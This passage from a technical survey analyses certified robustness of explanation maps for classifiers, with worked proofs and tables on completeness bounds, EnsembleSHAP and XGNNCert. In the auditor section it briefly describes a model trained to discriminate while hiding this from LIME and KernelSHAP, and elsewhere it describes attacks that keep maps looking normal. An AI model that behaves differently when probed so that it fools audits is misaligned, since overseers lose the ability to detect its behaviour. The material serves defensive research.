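The narrower attack, which changes the explanation but keeps the prediction, is worth stopping. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on three sets of medical images, using eight networks. They looked for altered images that kept the predicted class but lowered the importance of the pixels originally ranked highest. The explanation maps were often unstable even when the change was too small to see, although some methods held up clearly better than others. Repetto and colleagues give the example of a map that guides a biopsy, where a surgeon will take tissue from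 the wrong place if the map has moved, even if the label "malignant" is right. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports the same weakness in a newer kind of model, CLIP, which matches images with text. An attacker can steer CLIP's maps towards a chosen target while its predictions stay the same.

Within this limit, a valid explanation certificate covers every prediction-preserving attack of the stated size, because it holds at every point of the perturbation ball, including those where the class stays the same. It also holds at points where the class has flipped, which is more than it was designed to cover.

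The limit describes the attacker's goal and doesn't restrict what the attacker can do. Anyone who can alter an X-ray by ε to move the map can also alter it by ε to try to change the diagnosis. Repetto and colleagues also studied accidental damage from JPEG compression, loss of contrast and speckle noise, and nothing prevents that damage from changing the class either.

The doctor receives only the altered picture x', so she can use a certificate only if it is for x'. Distance is symmetric, so if x' lies within ε of the untouched X-ray x, then x also lies within ε of x', and the certificate limits how much the map on her screen can differ from the map for x. She therefore knows roughly what the original map looked like. If she also knew that the diagnosis hadn't changed, she could conclude that the network had much the same grounds for the same diagnosis on the untouched picture. Otherwise,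 she can conclude only that the two maps look alike, and one of them may belong to the opposite diagnosis.

She learns even less if the certificate holds the class fixed, as the one by Liu and colleagues does, because after a flip she can't infer from it which map the software would have displayed for the untouched X-ray.

The certificate stays true after a flip, but the user can then conclude only that the two maps look alike, not that the reasons behind the predictions are alike. In the linear example, the claim about reasons holds only up to a distance of 0.1, although the certified radius is infinite. One can calculate that distance for a linear function, but a network requires a prediction certificate to establish a distance within which no flip can happen.

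It is still reasonable to assume the narrower attack when something outside the certificate protects the class. A radiologist who reads every X-ray herself, and uses the network only to direct her attention, has her own check on the diagnosis. The assumption also fits an attacker who needs the predictions to stay unchanged. For example, a company that profits from its model's decisions may want to keep them but hide the reasons.

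### Four outcomes for three users

The certificate's value depends on how someone uses the map, so the table lists the possible outcomes for different people. It assumes that the certificate has a small tolerance and applies to the map the user sees.

| Outcome inside the ball | Doctor checking one diagnosis | Auditor looking for a forbidden feature | Analyst using odd maps as an alarm | Possible under the certificate? |
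|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class kept, map kept | No harm | Finding stands | Silent, rightly | Yes |
| Class kept, map changed | Right diagnosis, wrong region | Forbidden feature may vanish from the map | Rings for an attack on the map alone | No |
| Class flipped, map kept | Wrong diagnosis, familiar region | Map may omit the cause of the flip | Silent, wrongly | Yes |
| Class flipped, map changed | Wrong diagnosis, odd region that may raise doubts | New map may reveal the cause | Rings, rightly | No |

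The guarantee protects the doctor against a misplaced highlight. But if the class flips, she sees "no pneumonia" next to a bright spot that still lies over the cloudy patch. She might find this odd, or she might just as easily conclude that the network evaluated the patch and classified it as harmless, because a map of absolute values shows where the score is sensitive but not whether the patch counts for or against pneumonia.

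How much damage a flipped prediction does depends on the judgement of the person using the model. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* compares the model's class with the class a human expert would give and with the true class. An expert who reads the input correctly will notice an ordinary flip, so the attack succeeds only if she can't act on it. In the paper's example, a doctored traffic sign causes an accident only if the driver fails to take over in time.

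A flipped prediction is more troubling when the expert is wrong. Suppose the doctor has overlooked the pneumonia and the network has detected it. If an attacker flips the network's answer, it matches her mistaken diagnosis, and a certified map over a sensible part of the lung gives her one more reason to believe it. A prediction certificate would have prevented the flip, whereas the explanation certificate guarantees only that the map will still look sensible.

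### The auditor and the missing feature

An auditor cares more about whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as the district where a loan applicant lives, than about whether one prediction is right. If the certificate proves that the district stays unimportant on the map for every nearby input, it seems to give her the assurance she needs, even if the prediction is not certified.

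It may not be. Suppose that a bank's model has two class scores:

S_refuse = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and S_grant = 10x₃,

where x₁ measures debt, x₂ measures missed payments and x₃ encodes the district. For an applicant at (0.1, 0.05, 0) the scores are 0.5 and 0, and the model refuses the loan. The gradient map for "refuse" is (3, 4, 0) everywhere. It gives the district no importance at all, and its certified radius is infinite. Yet moving the same applicant to a district with x₃ = 0.06 raises the score for "grant" to 0.6, and the refusal turns into a loan.

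The map describes the refusal score correctly but leaves out the grant score, and the decision depends on the difference between the two. A map of that difference, S_refuse − S_grant, would have been (3, 4, 10) in absolute values, with the district ranked first. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) raises this objection to class activation maps that follow a single score, because they can miss the regions an attacker has used to raise the score of a false class. It proposes basing the map on the model's full decision.

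For the auditor, a flip with an unchanged map is evidence against the map, because if changing only the district reverses the decision, the decision relies on the district, whatever the map shows. It also matters which class the certificate follows. Once the loan is granted, software that explains the current prediction would show the map for "grant", which is (0, 0, 10), so no certificate for that software could have both a small tolerance and a ball that includes this flip. A certificate for the fixed class "refuse" can have both, and it would reassure the auditor about the district, which is the feature she came to check.

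The auditor also has to consider that the model's owner may be deceiving her. The owner has a motive to keep the decisions and change the explanations, and can alter the model as well as the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes such an attack on LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that explain a prediction by testing many modified copies of an input. Researchers trained a model to discriminate on realistic data but not on the unrealistic copies these methods produce, so the explanations didn't reveal the discrimination. A certificate against small changes to the input doesn't protect against this attack, because the attack leaves the input unchanged.

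### How a certified map silences the alarm

Noppel and Wressnegger note that progress in explanation methods has raised expectations that they can uncover attacks on the model. An analyst who sees a strange explanation map could set the input aside for inspection.

An explanation certificate works against this use. Suppose that the analyst has a collection of normal maps and raises an alarm when a new map is further than a distance t from all of them. Suppose also that the map for the untouched input x belongs to the collection. For every x' in the ball, the certificate guarantees

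D(E(x'), E(x)) ≤ δ.

If δ is no larger than t, the alarm can't go off for any x' in the ball, including every input on which the attacker has flipped the class. Without the explanation certificate, some flips might have produced a strange map and set off the alarm. The certificate proves that the alarm will miss all of them. To rule out flips in the ball, the analyst would need a prediction certificate.

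The analyst could still detect some flips with a different alarm, by keeping a separate collection of normal maps for each class and checking whether each map suits the predicted class. After a flip from class A to class B, a certified map still looks like a map for A. If normal maps for the two classes are far enough apart that E(x) is further than t + δ from every normal map for B, and D obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do, this alarm will detect every flip from A to B in the ball. The certificate helps here because it stops the attacker from giving the false class a map that suits it.

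The condition is hard to meet, though. "Pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" may both depend on the same part of the lung. A map for "dog" and a map for "wolf" will probably both highlight the animal. In the linear example, the two classes have exactly the same map, so no alarm based on the map can tell them apart.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) calls an explanation method robust if an adversarial perturbation cannot decouple the explanation from the prediction. This criterion is closer to what the analyst needs than an explanation certificate is. An explanation map that does not change when the prediction flips would satisfy the certificate but arguably fail this criterion.

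Attackers can keep a map looking normal even when the explanation has no certificate. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2018 by exploiting the gap between the classifier and the explanation method.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that certifying an explanation can remove a sign of attack that an analyst might otherwise notice. In one of their tests on time series, Wang and colleagues compared an attack that targeted only the class with one that also targeted the explanation. Both produced the attacker's chosen class in about 85 per cent of cases. On a scale up to 1, the explanation's agreement with the original was 0.258 under the first attack and 0.845 under the second. An analyst watching the explanation would have had a fair chance of noticing the first attack but a poor chance of noticing the second. These networks had no explanation certificate. With one, the explanation would have looked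 normal even under the first attack.

### A guarantee for the inputs that do flip

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026), the most direct later reply to the problem, changes what the certificate guarantees. Wang and Jia observe that theoretical work on robust attribution has largely considered only prediction-preserving attacks. They prove that if an attacker flips the class by changing a few words of a text, some of the changed words must appear in the list of most important words. They describe this as the first provable defence against explanation-preserving attacks.

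Their method works for classifiers that vote. From a text of d words, the system keeps k words at random, masks the others and asks a base model for a class. It repeats this many times and returns the class with the most votes. The importance of word i for the winning class y is

α_i = (1/d) · P(the base model answers y | word i is among the k words kept).

A word is important if the groups that contain it tend to vote for the winner. The scores are complete, since they add up to the winner's share of the vote. They also require almost no extra computation, because the system has already collected the votes.

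An example with a four-word text and groups of two words illustrates why changed words must appear in the explanation. Suppose that five of the six possible pairs vote "positive" and one, made up of words 2 and 3, votes "negative". An attacker who changes word 1 can influence only the three pairs that contain it. Flipping the class to "negative" takes four votes, counting a tie as no change, so the attacker must turn all three. Word 1 then appears in three negative pairs, words 2 and 3 in two each, and word 4 in one. The importance scores of words 1 to 4 for "negative" are therefore 3/12, 2/12, 2/12 and 1/12. Any flip achieved by changing only word 1 puts that word at the top of the list.

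The general theorem uses the same counting argument. Let Δ be the gap between the winner's share of the vote and the rival's. With two classes, the attacker has to change the votes of at least Δ/2 of all groups. Each of those groups contains at least one changed word, so the total importance of the changed words for the new class rises by at least Δ/(2k). An unchanged word can gain importance only from groups that it shares with a changed word, which limits how much its importance can rise. When the changed words must gain more than the others can, the theorem guarantees that at least r of them are among the top e. A larger Δ makes the guarantee stronger because the attacker must change more votes.

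The argument fails with three or more classes, although the printed theorem covers them. Wang and Jia explain that an attacker has to make more groups vote for the new class, but an attacker can also succeed by scattering the old winner's votes. Suppose twelve groups split into 5 for sport, 4 for business, 2 for world news and 1 for science. If the attacker turns two of the sport votes into science votes, the count becomes 3, 4, 2 and 3, and business wins without gaining a vote. If the changed words appear in none of the groups that voted for business, their importance for business is zero, and the list may leave them out. The guarantee therefore holds for questions with two answers, such as whether a film review is positive, but not for sorting news into several topics.

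To test whether the lists catch tampered words, Wang and Jia trained the classifier to react to trigger words, planted those words in film reviews, and asked for the five most important words. The lists contained 89 per cent of the planted words, compared with 49 per cent for Shapley values, a standard method that measures how much each word adds to different combinations of the others. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Wang and Jia applied Shapley values only to the base model, as applying them to the whole voting system would have taken too much computation. The proven share of changed words on the list rises when the list is longer and falls when the attacker may change more words.

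The analyst with the alarm can use this guarantee. An attacker can still flip the class, but can't also keep the changed words off the list. The list also includes unchanged words, so a person has to read it and pick out the changed ones. The guaranteed number depends on the votes for the original text, so an analyst who has only the altered text can't calculate it. She can know only how strong the guarantee was on test examples.

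The approach also depends on the attack changing only a few features. Wang and Jia extend it to pictures in which the attacker has altered a small patch. The doctor's X-ray is a harder case, because a faint change may affect every pixel. Every pixel on the list would then have been changed, so the guarantee would be true but she would learn nothing from it.

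## Explanations that must change when the prediction changes

The word scores of Wang and Jia are complete, and completeness also ties explanations to predictions in ordinary networks. If the numbers in an explanation map add up to the class score, an attacker can't change the score without changing some of the numbers. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives from this a lower bound on how much the maps must change when the predicted class changes.

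### The completeness argument

Write E_c(x) for the map that explains class c at x, where c can be any class and not just the predicted one. Suppose the classifier predicts y at x and y' at the altered input x'. Boopathy and colleagues measure the change as

D(x, x') = ½ (‖E_y(x) − E_y(x')‖₁ + ‖E_y'(x) − E_y'(x')‖₁).

The ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the entries, ignoring their signs. Each class's map at x' is compared with the map for the same class at x, so "pneumonia" is never compared with "no pneumonia". Their Proposition 1 states that if the maps are complete, then

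D(x, x') ≥ ½ (S_y(x) − S_y'(x)).

The right-hand side is half the original margin between the two classes. It doesn't depend on the size of the attack.

The proof takes a few lines. The sizes of a list of numbers add up to at least as much as the numbers themselves, because positive and negative numbers can cancel. By completeness, the entries of E_y(x) − E_y(x') add up to S_y(x) − S_y(x'), and the same holds for y'. Therefore

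‖E_y(x) − E_y(x')‖₁ ≥ S_y(x) − S_y(x'),

‖E_y'(x) − E_y'(x')‖₁ ≥ S_y'(x') − S_y'(x).

Together, the two right-hand sides come to

[S_y(x) − S_y'(x)] + [S_y'(x') − S_y(x')].

The first bracket is the original margin. The second can't be negative, because the classifier predicts y' at x'. Dropping the second bracket and halving what remains gives the proposition.

Class activation maps qualify. Integrated gradients does too, because the baseline score cancels when one subtracts two maps for the same class.

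Suppose that "pneumonia" has a score of 3 and "no pneumonia" a score of 1. To flip the diagnosis, an attacker has to lower the first score, raise the second, or do both until the scores meet. The two changes must add up to at least 2, so D is at least 1.

For the linear classifier s = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the plain gradient is (3, 4) on both sides of the boundary, but the input-times-gradient map changes. This map multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the feature, and it is complete here because s has no constant term. At x = (0.1, 0.05), the map for "pneumonia" is (0.3, 0.2), which adds up to the score of 0.5. At (0.034, −0.038), just past the boundary, it is (0.102, −0.152), which adds up to −0.05. The map has moved by 0.198 + 0.352 = 0.55. The map for "no pneumonia", whose score is −s, has moved by the same amount, so D is 0.55. The original margin is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, so the proposition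 requires D to be at least 0.5.

### Turning the bound into a prediction certificate

The inequality also works in reverse. Suppose someone proves that, for every x' in the perturbation ball and every rival class j,

½ (‖E_y(x) − E_y(x')‖₁ + ‖E_j(x) − E_j(x')‖₁) < ½ (S_y(x) − S_j(x)).

Suppose a proof shows that, throughout the ball, the maps change by less than the proposition requires for a change of class. Then no x' in the ball can have a different predicted class, so the explanation certificate also certifies the prediction over the same ball. Computing the required change takes only one run of the classifier on x. The required change is smallest for the runner-up class, but the proof must cover the other rival classes too.

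None of the published explanation certificates described earlier takes this form, since they compare ranks or angles or follow only one class. A certificate based on smoothing could take it. Averaging complete maps over noise produces a map that adds up to the averaged score, and a tight enough bound on that map would protect the class with the highest averaged score. That class can differ from the base model's prediction and from the winner of the majority vote that Cohen and colleagues certify. But Levine and colleagues replace the map's entries with ones and zeros, and Anani and colleagues replace them with labels, so their maps no longer add up to a class score.

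The proposition is less useful to a doctor who looks at the maps. In the example with scores of 3 and 1, the attacker has to change the two maps by a total of 2. Spread evenly over two 784-pixel maps, that is about 0.0013 per pixel, which nobody would see. The software would normally display only the map for the predicted class. Without the attack, the doctor would see a "pneumonia" map with a total of 3. With it, she may see a "no pneumonia" map that also has a total of 3 and looks much the same. Someone could detect the change by computing both maps for the original and altered X-rays, but the doctor has only the altered one.

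The proposition also affects how researchers should test explanation methods. A test that treats every change in the map as a fault will penalize complete maps for changing when the scores change. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the current notion of attribution robustness largely ignores differences in the model's outputs. They propose a metric intended to expose weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the network.

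### Measures that can miss a flip

Completeness alone isn't enough, because the wrong measure can discard the information that it provides. Take a classifier with three features and the scores

S_A = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and S_B = 2x₃.

At (0.1, 0.05, 0.1) the scores are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so the classifier predicts A. The input-times-gradient maps are (0.3, 0.2, 0) for A and (0, 0, 0.2) for B, and both are complete.

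An attacker now shrinks x₁ and x₂ to 30 per cent of their values. The score for A falls to 0.15 and B wins. The map for A becomes (0.09, 0.06, 0), and the map for B stays as it was. In both maps the features keep their order, so top-k overlap is 100 per cent for any k, and rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, is 1. Every entry in the map for A shrinks by the same factor, so the cosine similarity is also 1. All three measures ignore the overall size of a map, even though the entries of a complete map add up to the class score. The ℓ1 measure gives D = ½(0.35 + 0) = 0.175, which is above the required 0.15. Rescaling a map for display by dividing every entry by the largest one also removes the total.

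A measure that covers only one class fails in a different way, because it can miss a change in another class's map. Suppose the attacker leaves x₁ and x₂ alone and raises x₃ to 0.26. The score for B rises to 0.52 and exceeds A's. The map for A hasn't changed, so even the ℓ1 norm is zero if it covers only A. With both classes included, D is ½(0 + 0.32) = 0.16.

Some other measures still give a bound, but a weaker one. The ℓ2 norm of a map with d entries can be up to √d times smaller than its ℓ1 norm. This factor is 28 for a 784-pixel picture and about 388 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values. Averaging over all C classes also weakens the bound, because an attacker needs to change the maps for only two of them.

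| Measure of change between complete maps | Smallest change that a flip can cause, for an original margin m |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm, averaged over the old and new class | m/2 |
| ℓ1 norm, averaged over all C classes | m/C |
| ℓ2 norm, averaged over the old and new class | m/(2√d) |
| Any norm, for one class only | 0 |
| Top-k overlap, rank correlation or cosine similarity | 0 |

### Using the gradient of the margin

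The plain gradient map isn't complete, and in the linear example it stays the same when the class flips. It can still yield a prediction certificate if one uses the size of the gradient as well as its stability.

Let m(x) = S_y(x) − S_j(x) be the margin over a rival class j, and let ∇m be its gradient. Suppose that for every z in the ball

‖∇m(z) − ∇m(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The gradient's length is then at most ‖∇m(x)‖ + δ anywhere in the ball, and the margin can't fall faster than that per unit of distance. On a straight line from x to x', which is no longer than ε, the margin therefore falls by at most ε times that rate:

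m(x') ≥ m(x) − ε(‖∇m(x)‖ + δ).

The classifier can't switch to class j while the right-hand side is positive. The argument also works for ReLU networks, because their scores are continuous even where their gradients jump.

Suppose the margin over a rival class is 2 at x, and the margin's gradient has length 3 there and changes by at most δ = 1 within distance ε = 0.25. Then the margin at any point x' within that distance is at least 2 − 0.25 × (3 + 1) = 1, so the prediction cannot switch to this rival. A full prediction certificate repeats the calculation for every rival. These lengths are ℓ2 norms. For an ℓ∞ ball, where the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the calculation uses the ℓ1 norm for the gradient and its change.

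In the linear example, the margin s − (−s) is 1 at x, and its gradient is (6, 8), which has length 10. The gradient is constant, so δ = 0, and the formula gives a safe distance of 1/10 = 0.1, which is the exact distance to the boundary. The ordinary explanation certificate had an infinite radius because it used only the fact that the gradient is constant.

The formula requires the gradient of the margin, not the gradient of a single class score. The bank's model from the previous section refused a loan with scores of 0.5 for "refuse" and 0 for "grant". The gradient of the refusal score is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5 and would give a safe distance of 0.1. The gradient of the margin is (3, 4, −10), which has length about 11.2, so the true safe distance is 0.045.

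*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) contains an earlier version of this argument. It divides the margin over each rival by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the margin in the neighbourhood, and takes the smallest result as a distance within which no attack can succeed. The sum ‖∇m(x)‖ + δ is an upper limit on that slope, and sometimes a very loose one. For example, the score s = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x) has a margin of 2 at x = 0, where the margin's gradient is 20. The gradient swings between 20 and −20, so δ is 40, and dividing the margin by the sum certifies a distance of 2/60, or about 0.033. Dividing by the steepest slope would give 0.1, although the class never changes at any distance.

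The risk of a large δ is real in ReLU networks, because a proof has to allow for the gradient jumps that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes.

Training seems to make a considerable difference. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, compared the gradient at x with the gradient at the closest point their attacks found across the decision boundary. The ℓ2 distance between them was 8.48 for an ImageNet classifier with standard training and 0.41 for one with adversarial training against ℓ2 changes of up to 3. The adversarially trained classifier is therefore the more promising candidate for a small δ. But the comparison involves only two points, and a certificate needs a bound for the whole ball.

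They also prove that if the gradient map changes by at most λ per unit of distance, it lies within λ‖x − x'‖ of a vector perpendicular to the closest decision boundary, where x' is the closest point on that boundary. This result also requires the gradient of the margin. The bank's map for "refuse" is (3, 4, 0) everywhere, so λ is zero and the map should be perpendicular to the boundary, but the true perpendicular is (3, 4, −10). The boundary's direction also does not determine how far away it is.

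### Attacks and training with the two-class measure

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker could flip the class and keep the displayed map looking normal. Boopathy and colleagues argue that such attacks look easy only because earlier work compared the map for one class. To test this, they searched for altered pictures that flipped the class while changing the maps as little as possible, using several measures of change.

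They divided each change by the range of values in the original map to compare explanation methods. For class activation maps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the smallest ℓ1 change they found was 1.95 when the attack had to preserve one class's map and 2.50 when it had to preserve two. The one-class figure was about three times as sensitive to the size of the perturbation ball. For integrated gradients, the figures were almost equal, at 4.95 and 4.98. So the gap in the one-class measure is certain in theory, but these attacks exploited it only for some maps.

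The bound was also fairly tight, as these attacks changed the maps by only about a fifth more than the minimum. On handwritten digits, the median change was 9.82 and the median lower bound was 8.11. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 4.36 and 3.54.

Boopathy and colleagues then trained networks to keep D small. They included every wrong class, because a defender doesn't know which one an attacker will choose, and weighted each by the probability the network gives it at x'. At each training step, they used an attack to find the point in the ball where this weighted change is largest, and added that change to the ordinary loss as a penalty. Unlike adversarial training, this method doesn't train the network to classify the altered pictures correctly.

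The table shows the share of 200 handwritten digits that small networks classified correctly after a 200-step attack. The perturbation size ε is the largest change the attack can make to any pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The defensive training used ε = 0.3.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial | 0.980 | 0.890 | 0.000 |
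| One-class penalty | 0.975 | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| Many-class penalty | 0.950 | 0.790 | 0.140 |

The difference between 0.790 and 0.125 is expected from the completeness argument, because penalizing change only in the true class's map leaves an attacker free to raise another class's score. The many-class penalty also made the explanations more stable. When an attack with ε = 0.3 targeted only the map, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.913 with this penalty, 0.857 after adversarial training, and −0.085 after ordinary training.

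On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and changes of up to 8 brightness steps, accuracy was 0.270 with the many-class penalty, 0.065 with the one-class penalty and 0.170 with adversarial training. With a smaller network, the many-class penalty had no clear lead on a sample of 200 pictures. Its accuracy was 0.215 against the one-class penalty's 0.265 under 200-step attacks, and 0.235 against 0.220 under 10-step attacks. At least one of these two sets of results must have mislabelled rows, because the accuracy on unaltered pictures also differs between them for the same method, and the number of attack steps can't affect that.

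These results come from empirical tests in 2020 and are not certificates. The training lowers D at the points an attack finds, whereas a certificate would require a proof that D stays below half the margin throughout the ball, for every rival class. Boopathy and colleagues did check whether the defence was merely confusing weak attacks, a common problem in such tests. Accuracy on the digits fell from 0.935 after one attack step to 0.790 after 100, and was still 0.790 after 200.

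### Which changed words must appear in the explanation

Completeness sets a minimum for the total change in the maps but doesn't determine where the change appears. Wang and Jia's theorem also addresses where the change appears for random subspace methods, which are classifiers that vote on random groups of k out of d words.

The theorem concerns the certified detection size. Suppose that the attacker may change at most T words and the explanation lists the e most important words for the predicted class. The certified detection size is the largest number r for which

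every x' with at most T changed words and a different predicted class has at least r changed words on its list.

This guarantee applies only to texts whose class has flipped. It does not limit how many such texts there are, and it holds trivially if there are none. It constrains the list at x' but not how closely that list resembles the one at x, so an unchanged word may drop off the list without violating the guarantee.

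For one changed word and two classes, the theorem's main condition for r = 1 simplifies to

α_min + Δ/(2k) ≥ α_(e) + (k − 1)/(d(d − 1)).

Here α_min and α_(e) are the lowest and the e-th highest importance scores for the losing class in the original text, and Δ is the gap between the two classes' vote shares. The left-hand side is the least importance the changed word can have after a flip. The last term on the right is the most importance an unchanged word can gain.

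Suppose a text has 20 words, with groups of four, and the vote is 60 per cent to 40. The scores for the losing class add up to 0.4, or 0.02 per word if they are equal. To flip the result, the changed word has to gain at least 0.2/8 = 0.025, which brings it to 0.045. An unchanged word can gain at most 3/380, or about 0.008, which brings it to 0.028, so the changed word must come first. If the original scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.03, an attacker could change a word that scored 0.01. That word would be certain to reach only 0.035, while an unchanged word could rise to 0.038. A list of the five highest-scoring words would still be certain to include the changed word if the fifth-highest original score was no more than 0.027.

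Wang and Jia estimate the scores and vote shares from 10,000 random groups per text, and use upper and lower limits that hold with 99 per cent confidence. The guarantee is stronger when the vote is lopsided, the scores for the losing class are even, and each group contains a small share of the words.

The theorem's failure with three or more classes resembles that of the one-class measure, because the theorem uses only the scores for the new class. The completeness argument also counts the old class, so it still holds when an attack spreads the old winner's votes across other classes. In the earlier example of news topics, sport led business by one vote in twelve until the attacker turned two sport votes into science votes. The scores for business didn't change, but those for sport fell by a total of 2/12. D is therefore at least 1/12, which is more than the 1/24 that the proposition requires.

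Restricting the theorem to two classes doesn't fix it either if the attacker can change several words. The proof assumes that the changed words' total importance for the new class rises by at least Δ/(2k). But an attacker can turn a group with two changed words away from the new class and replace the lost vote with one from a group that contains only one changed word. These two switches leave the vote count unchanged but lower the changed words' total importance for the new class.

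This can defeat the guarantee. Take a text of 17 words and all 136 groups of two, where 51 groups vote for the losing class and each word belongs to six of those 51. The theorem guarantees that if changing four words flips the prediction, one of them will then rank first. Suppose the attacker picks four words whose six pairings with one another all vote for the losing class. The attacker switches those six groups to the other class and switches 24 other groups to the losing class, six for each changed word. The class that was losing now wins by 69 votes to 67. Each changed word belongs to 9 of the groups that vote for it. But an unchanged word that was originally paired with none of the four in its six groups, and is now paired with all four, belongs to 10 and ranks first. The theorem holds for one changed word and two classes. With more changed words, it must subtract an allowance for groups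 that contain several of them, which would lower the certified numbers.

These gaps affect the paper's strongest results, which are on images. Wang and Jia divided each image into small square patches, showed the base model 5 per cent of them at a time and listed the most important 5 per cent. The certified share is the fraction of the changed patches that, according to the theorem, must be on the list.

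| Pictures | Classes | Accuracy without attack | Certified share, 1 changed patch | Certified share, 5 changed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 72% | 90% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 10 | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 70% | 86% | 63% |

All three tasks have far more than two classes, so the theorem doesn't support any of these shares.

The tests on text don't depend on the proof. In one, an attack replaced words with synonyms until the class flipped. It succeeded on 92 per cent of short sentences from film reviews, with an average of about 2.5 replacements. An explanation listing ten words included 84 per cent of the replaced words, slightly fewer than the 86 per cent for Shapley values for the base model. But these sentences have only about 21 words, so a list of ten covers nearly half of each one. On full film reviews, the attack succeeded 56 per cent of the time and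 replaced about 14 words on average, more than a list of ten can hold. The list included 29 per cent of the replaced words, compared with 24 per cent for Shapley values.

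## Certifying both by voting over parts of the input

Wang and Jia's guarantee about changed words applies only after an attacker has flipped the class. Li and colleagues also count votes over parts of the input, but their system, XGNNCert, uses the votes to guarantee both that the class does not flip and that part of the explanation stays the same. It is a joint certificate because both guarantees cover the same altered inputs.

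### Graph classifiers and what the certificate requires

XGNNCert works with graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN starts with features for each node, such as an atom's chemical element, and repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. A graph classifier then pools the results into one class for the whole graph. An edge explanation lists the k edges with the highest importance scores for that class.

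Write L(G) for the list of k edges that the system returns for a graph G. Li and colleagues call the system (M, λ)-certifiably robust at G if every graph G' that an attacker can make by adding or deleting at most M edges satisfies

f(G') = f(G) and |L(G') ∩ L(G)| ≥ λ.

The first condition is a prediction certificate, and the second is an explanation certificate based on top-k overlap. If M = 3, k = 6 and λ = 4, no three edge changes can alter the class or push more than two edges out of the top six. A smaller λ allows more change in the explanation, so M can be larger.

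### Dividing the graph and filling the gaps

The system first sorts edges into T groups. It turns the numbers of an edge's two nodes into a string and applies a hash function, a fixed calculation that spreads inputs almost evenly over a large range of numbers. The remainder when the output is divided by T determines the edge's group. The group depends only on the two node numbers, so an attacker can't move an edge to another group by changing other edges.

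The groups alone are too sparse for an explanation method. In SG+House, one of the five test datasets, the graphs average about 14 nodes and 16 edges, and the true explanation is a small house shape. With T = 70, most groups are empty and nearly all the rest contain a single edge, and no explanation method could recognize a house from one edge.

Li and colleagues fill the gaps with edges from the complete graph, which joins every pair of nodes. They sort these possible edges into the same T groups. The hybrid subgraph for group i contains the real edges in group i and all the possible edges from a random selection of other groups. By default, they select a share p = 0.3 of the 70 groups, which is 21 of the other 69. A graph with 14 nodes has 91 possible edges, so each hybrid subgraph receives about 27 filler edges. It never receives filler from its own group, because that would hide whether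 the group's real edges were present.

The filler depends on the nodes but not on the graph's edges, so an attacker who adds or deletes one edge changes only the hybrid subgraph for that edge's group. M changed edges therefore affect at most M hybrid subgraphs, and fewer if some of the edges share a group.

This argument requires G and G' to use the same selection of filler. The printed algorithm draws the selection at random, and a program that made a new draw for each graph could change all 70 subgraphs at once. The guarantee is deterministic, as Li and colleagues describe it, if the system fixes the selection in advance.

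### Voting on the class and on the edges

The base classifier assigns a class to each hybrid subgraph, and the class with the most votes, y, becomes the prediction. Write n_c for the number of votes for class c. The explanation method then scores the edges in every subgraph that voted for y. An edge e gets a vote from a subgraph if it is in the top share γ of that subgraph's edges, where γ is 0.3 by default:

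n_e = number of subgraphs that voted for y and have e in their top share γ.

The explanation L(G) consists of the k edges of G with the most votes. Filler edges can also receive votes, but L(G) can include a filler edge only if G contains it.

The filler lets each edge receive more than one vote. With p = 0.3 and T = 70, a real edge appears in its own group's subgraph and as filler in about 21 others. Without filler, it would appear once and get at most one vote. Changing a single edge can move one vote from a listed edge to its competitor, which is enough to overturn a lead of one vote. This explains why Li and colleagues measured a certified size of zero for p = 0.

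### The theorem and a worked example

Let b be the class with the second-highest vote. Each changed edge can move at most one vote from y to b, so the prediction is safe for

M ≤ M_class = ⌊(n_y − n_b + t − 1)/2⌋.

The system breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so t is 1 if that class is y and 0 otherwise.

The explanation needs a similar count. For fewer than λ of the original edges to stay on the list, at least k − λ + 1 new edges must enter it. Let l be the listed edge with the λ-th highest vote. Let h be the edge with the (k − λ + 1)-th highest vote among the possible newcomers, which are the real edges outside the list and the M absent edges with the most votes. The explanation is safe up to M_edge, the largest M for which

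n_l − n_h + t' > 2M,

where t' breaks ties between edges in the same way. If k = 6 and λ = 2, five newcomers would have to enter, so h is the fifth-strongest of them and a single strong newcomer does no harm. The edge h can change with M because an attacker with a larger budget can add more absent edges. The joint guarantee is

M* = min(M_class, M_edge).

Suppose 70 subgraphs vote 45 to 25 for class y over another class, and y has the lower class number. The prediction tolerates 10 changed edges, because the vote would be tied at 35 to 35 and the tie goes to y. Without the tie rule in its favour, it would tolerate 9. Suppose also that edge l has 15 votes and edge h has 2, and that h stays the same as M grows. The lead of 13 votes is more than 2 × 6 but less than 2 × 7, so the explanation tolerates 6 changes. The joint guarantee is the smaller of the two tolerances, which is 6.

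Now suppose the class vote is 38 to 32 and the edge votes are the same as before. The prediction then tolerates only 3 changes, so the joint guarantee falls to 3.

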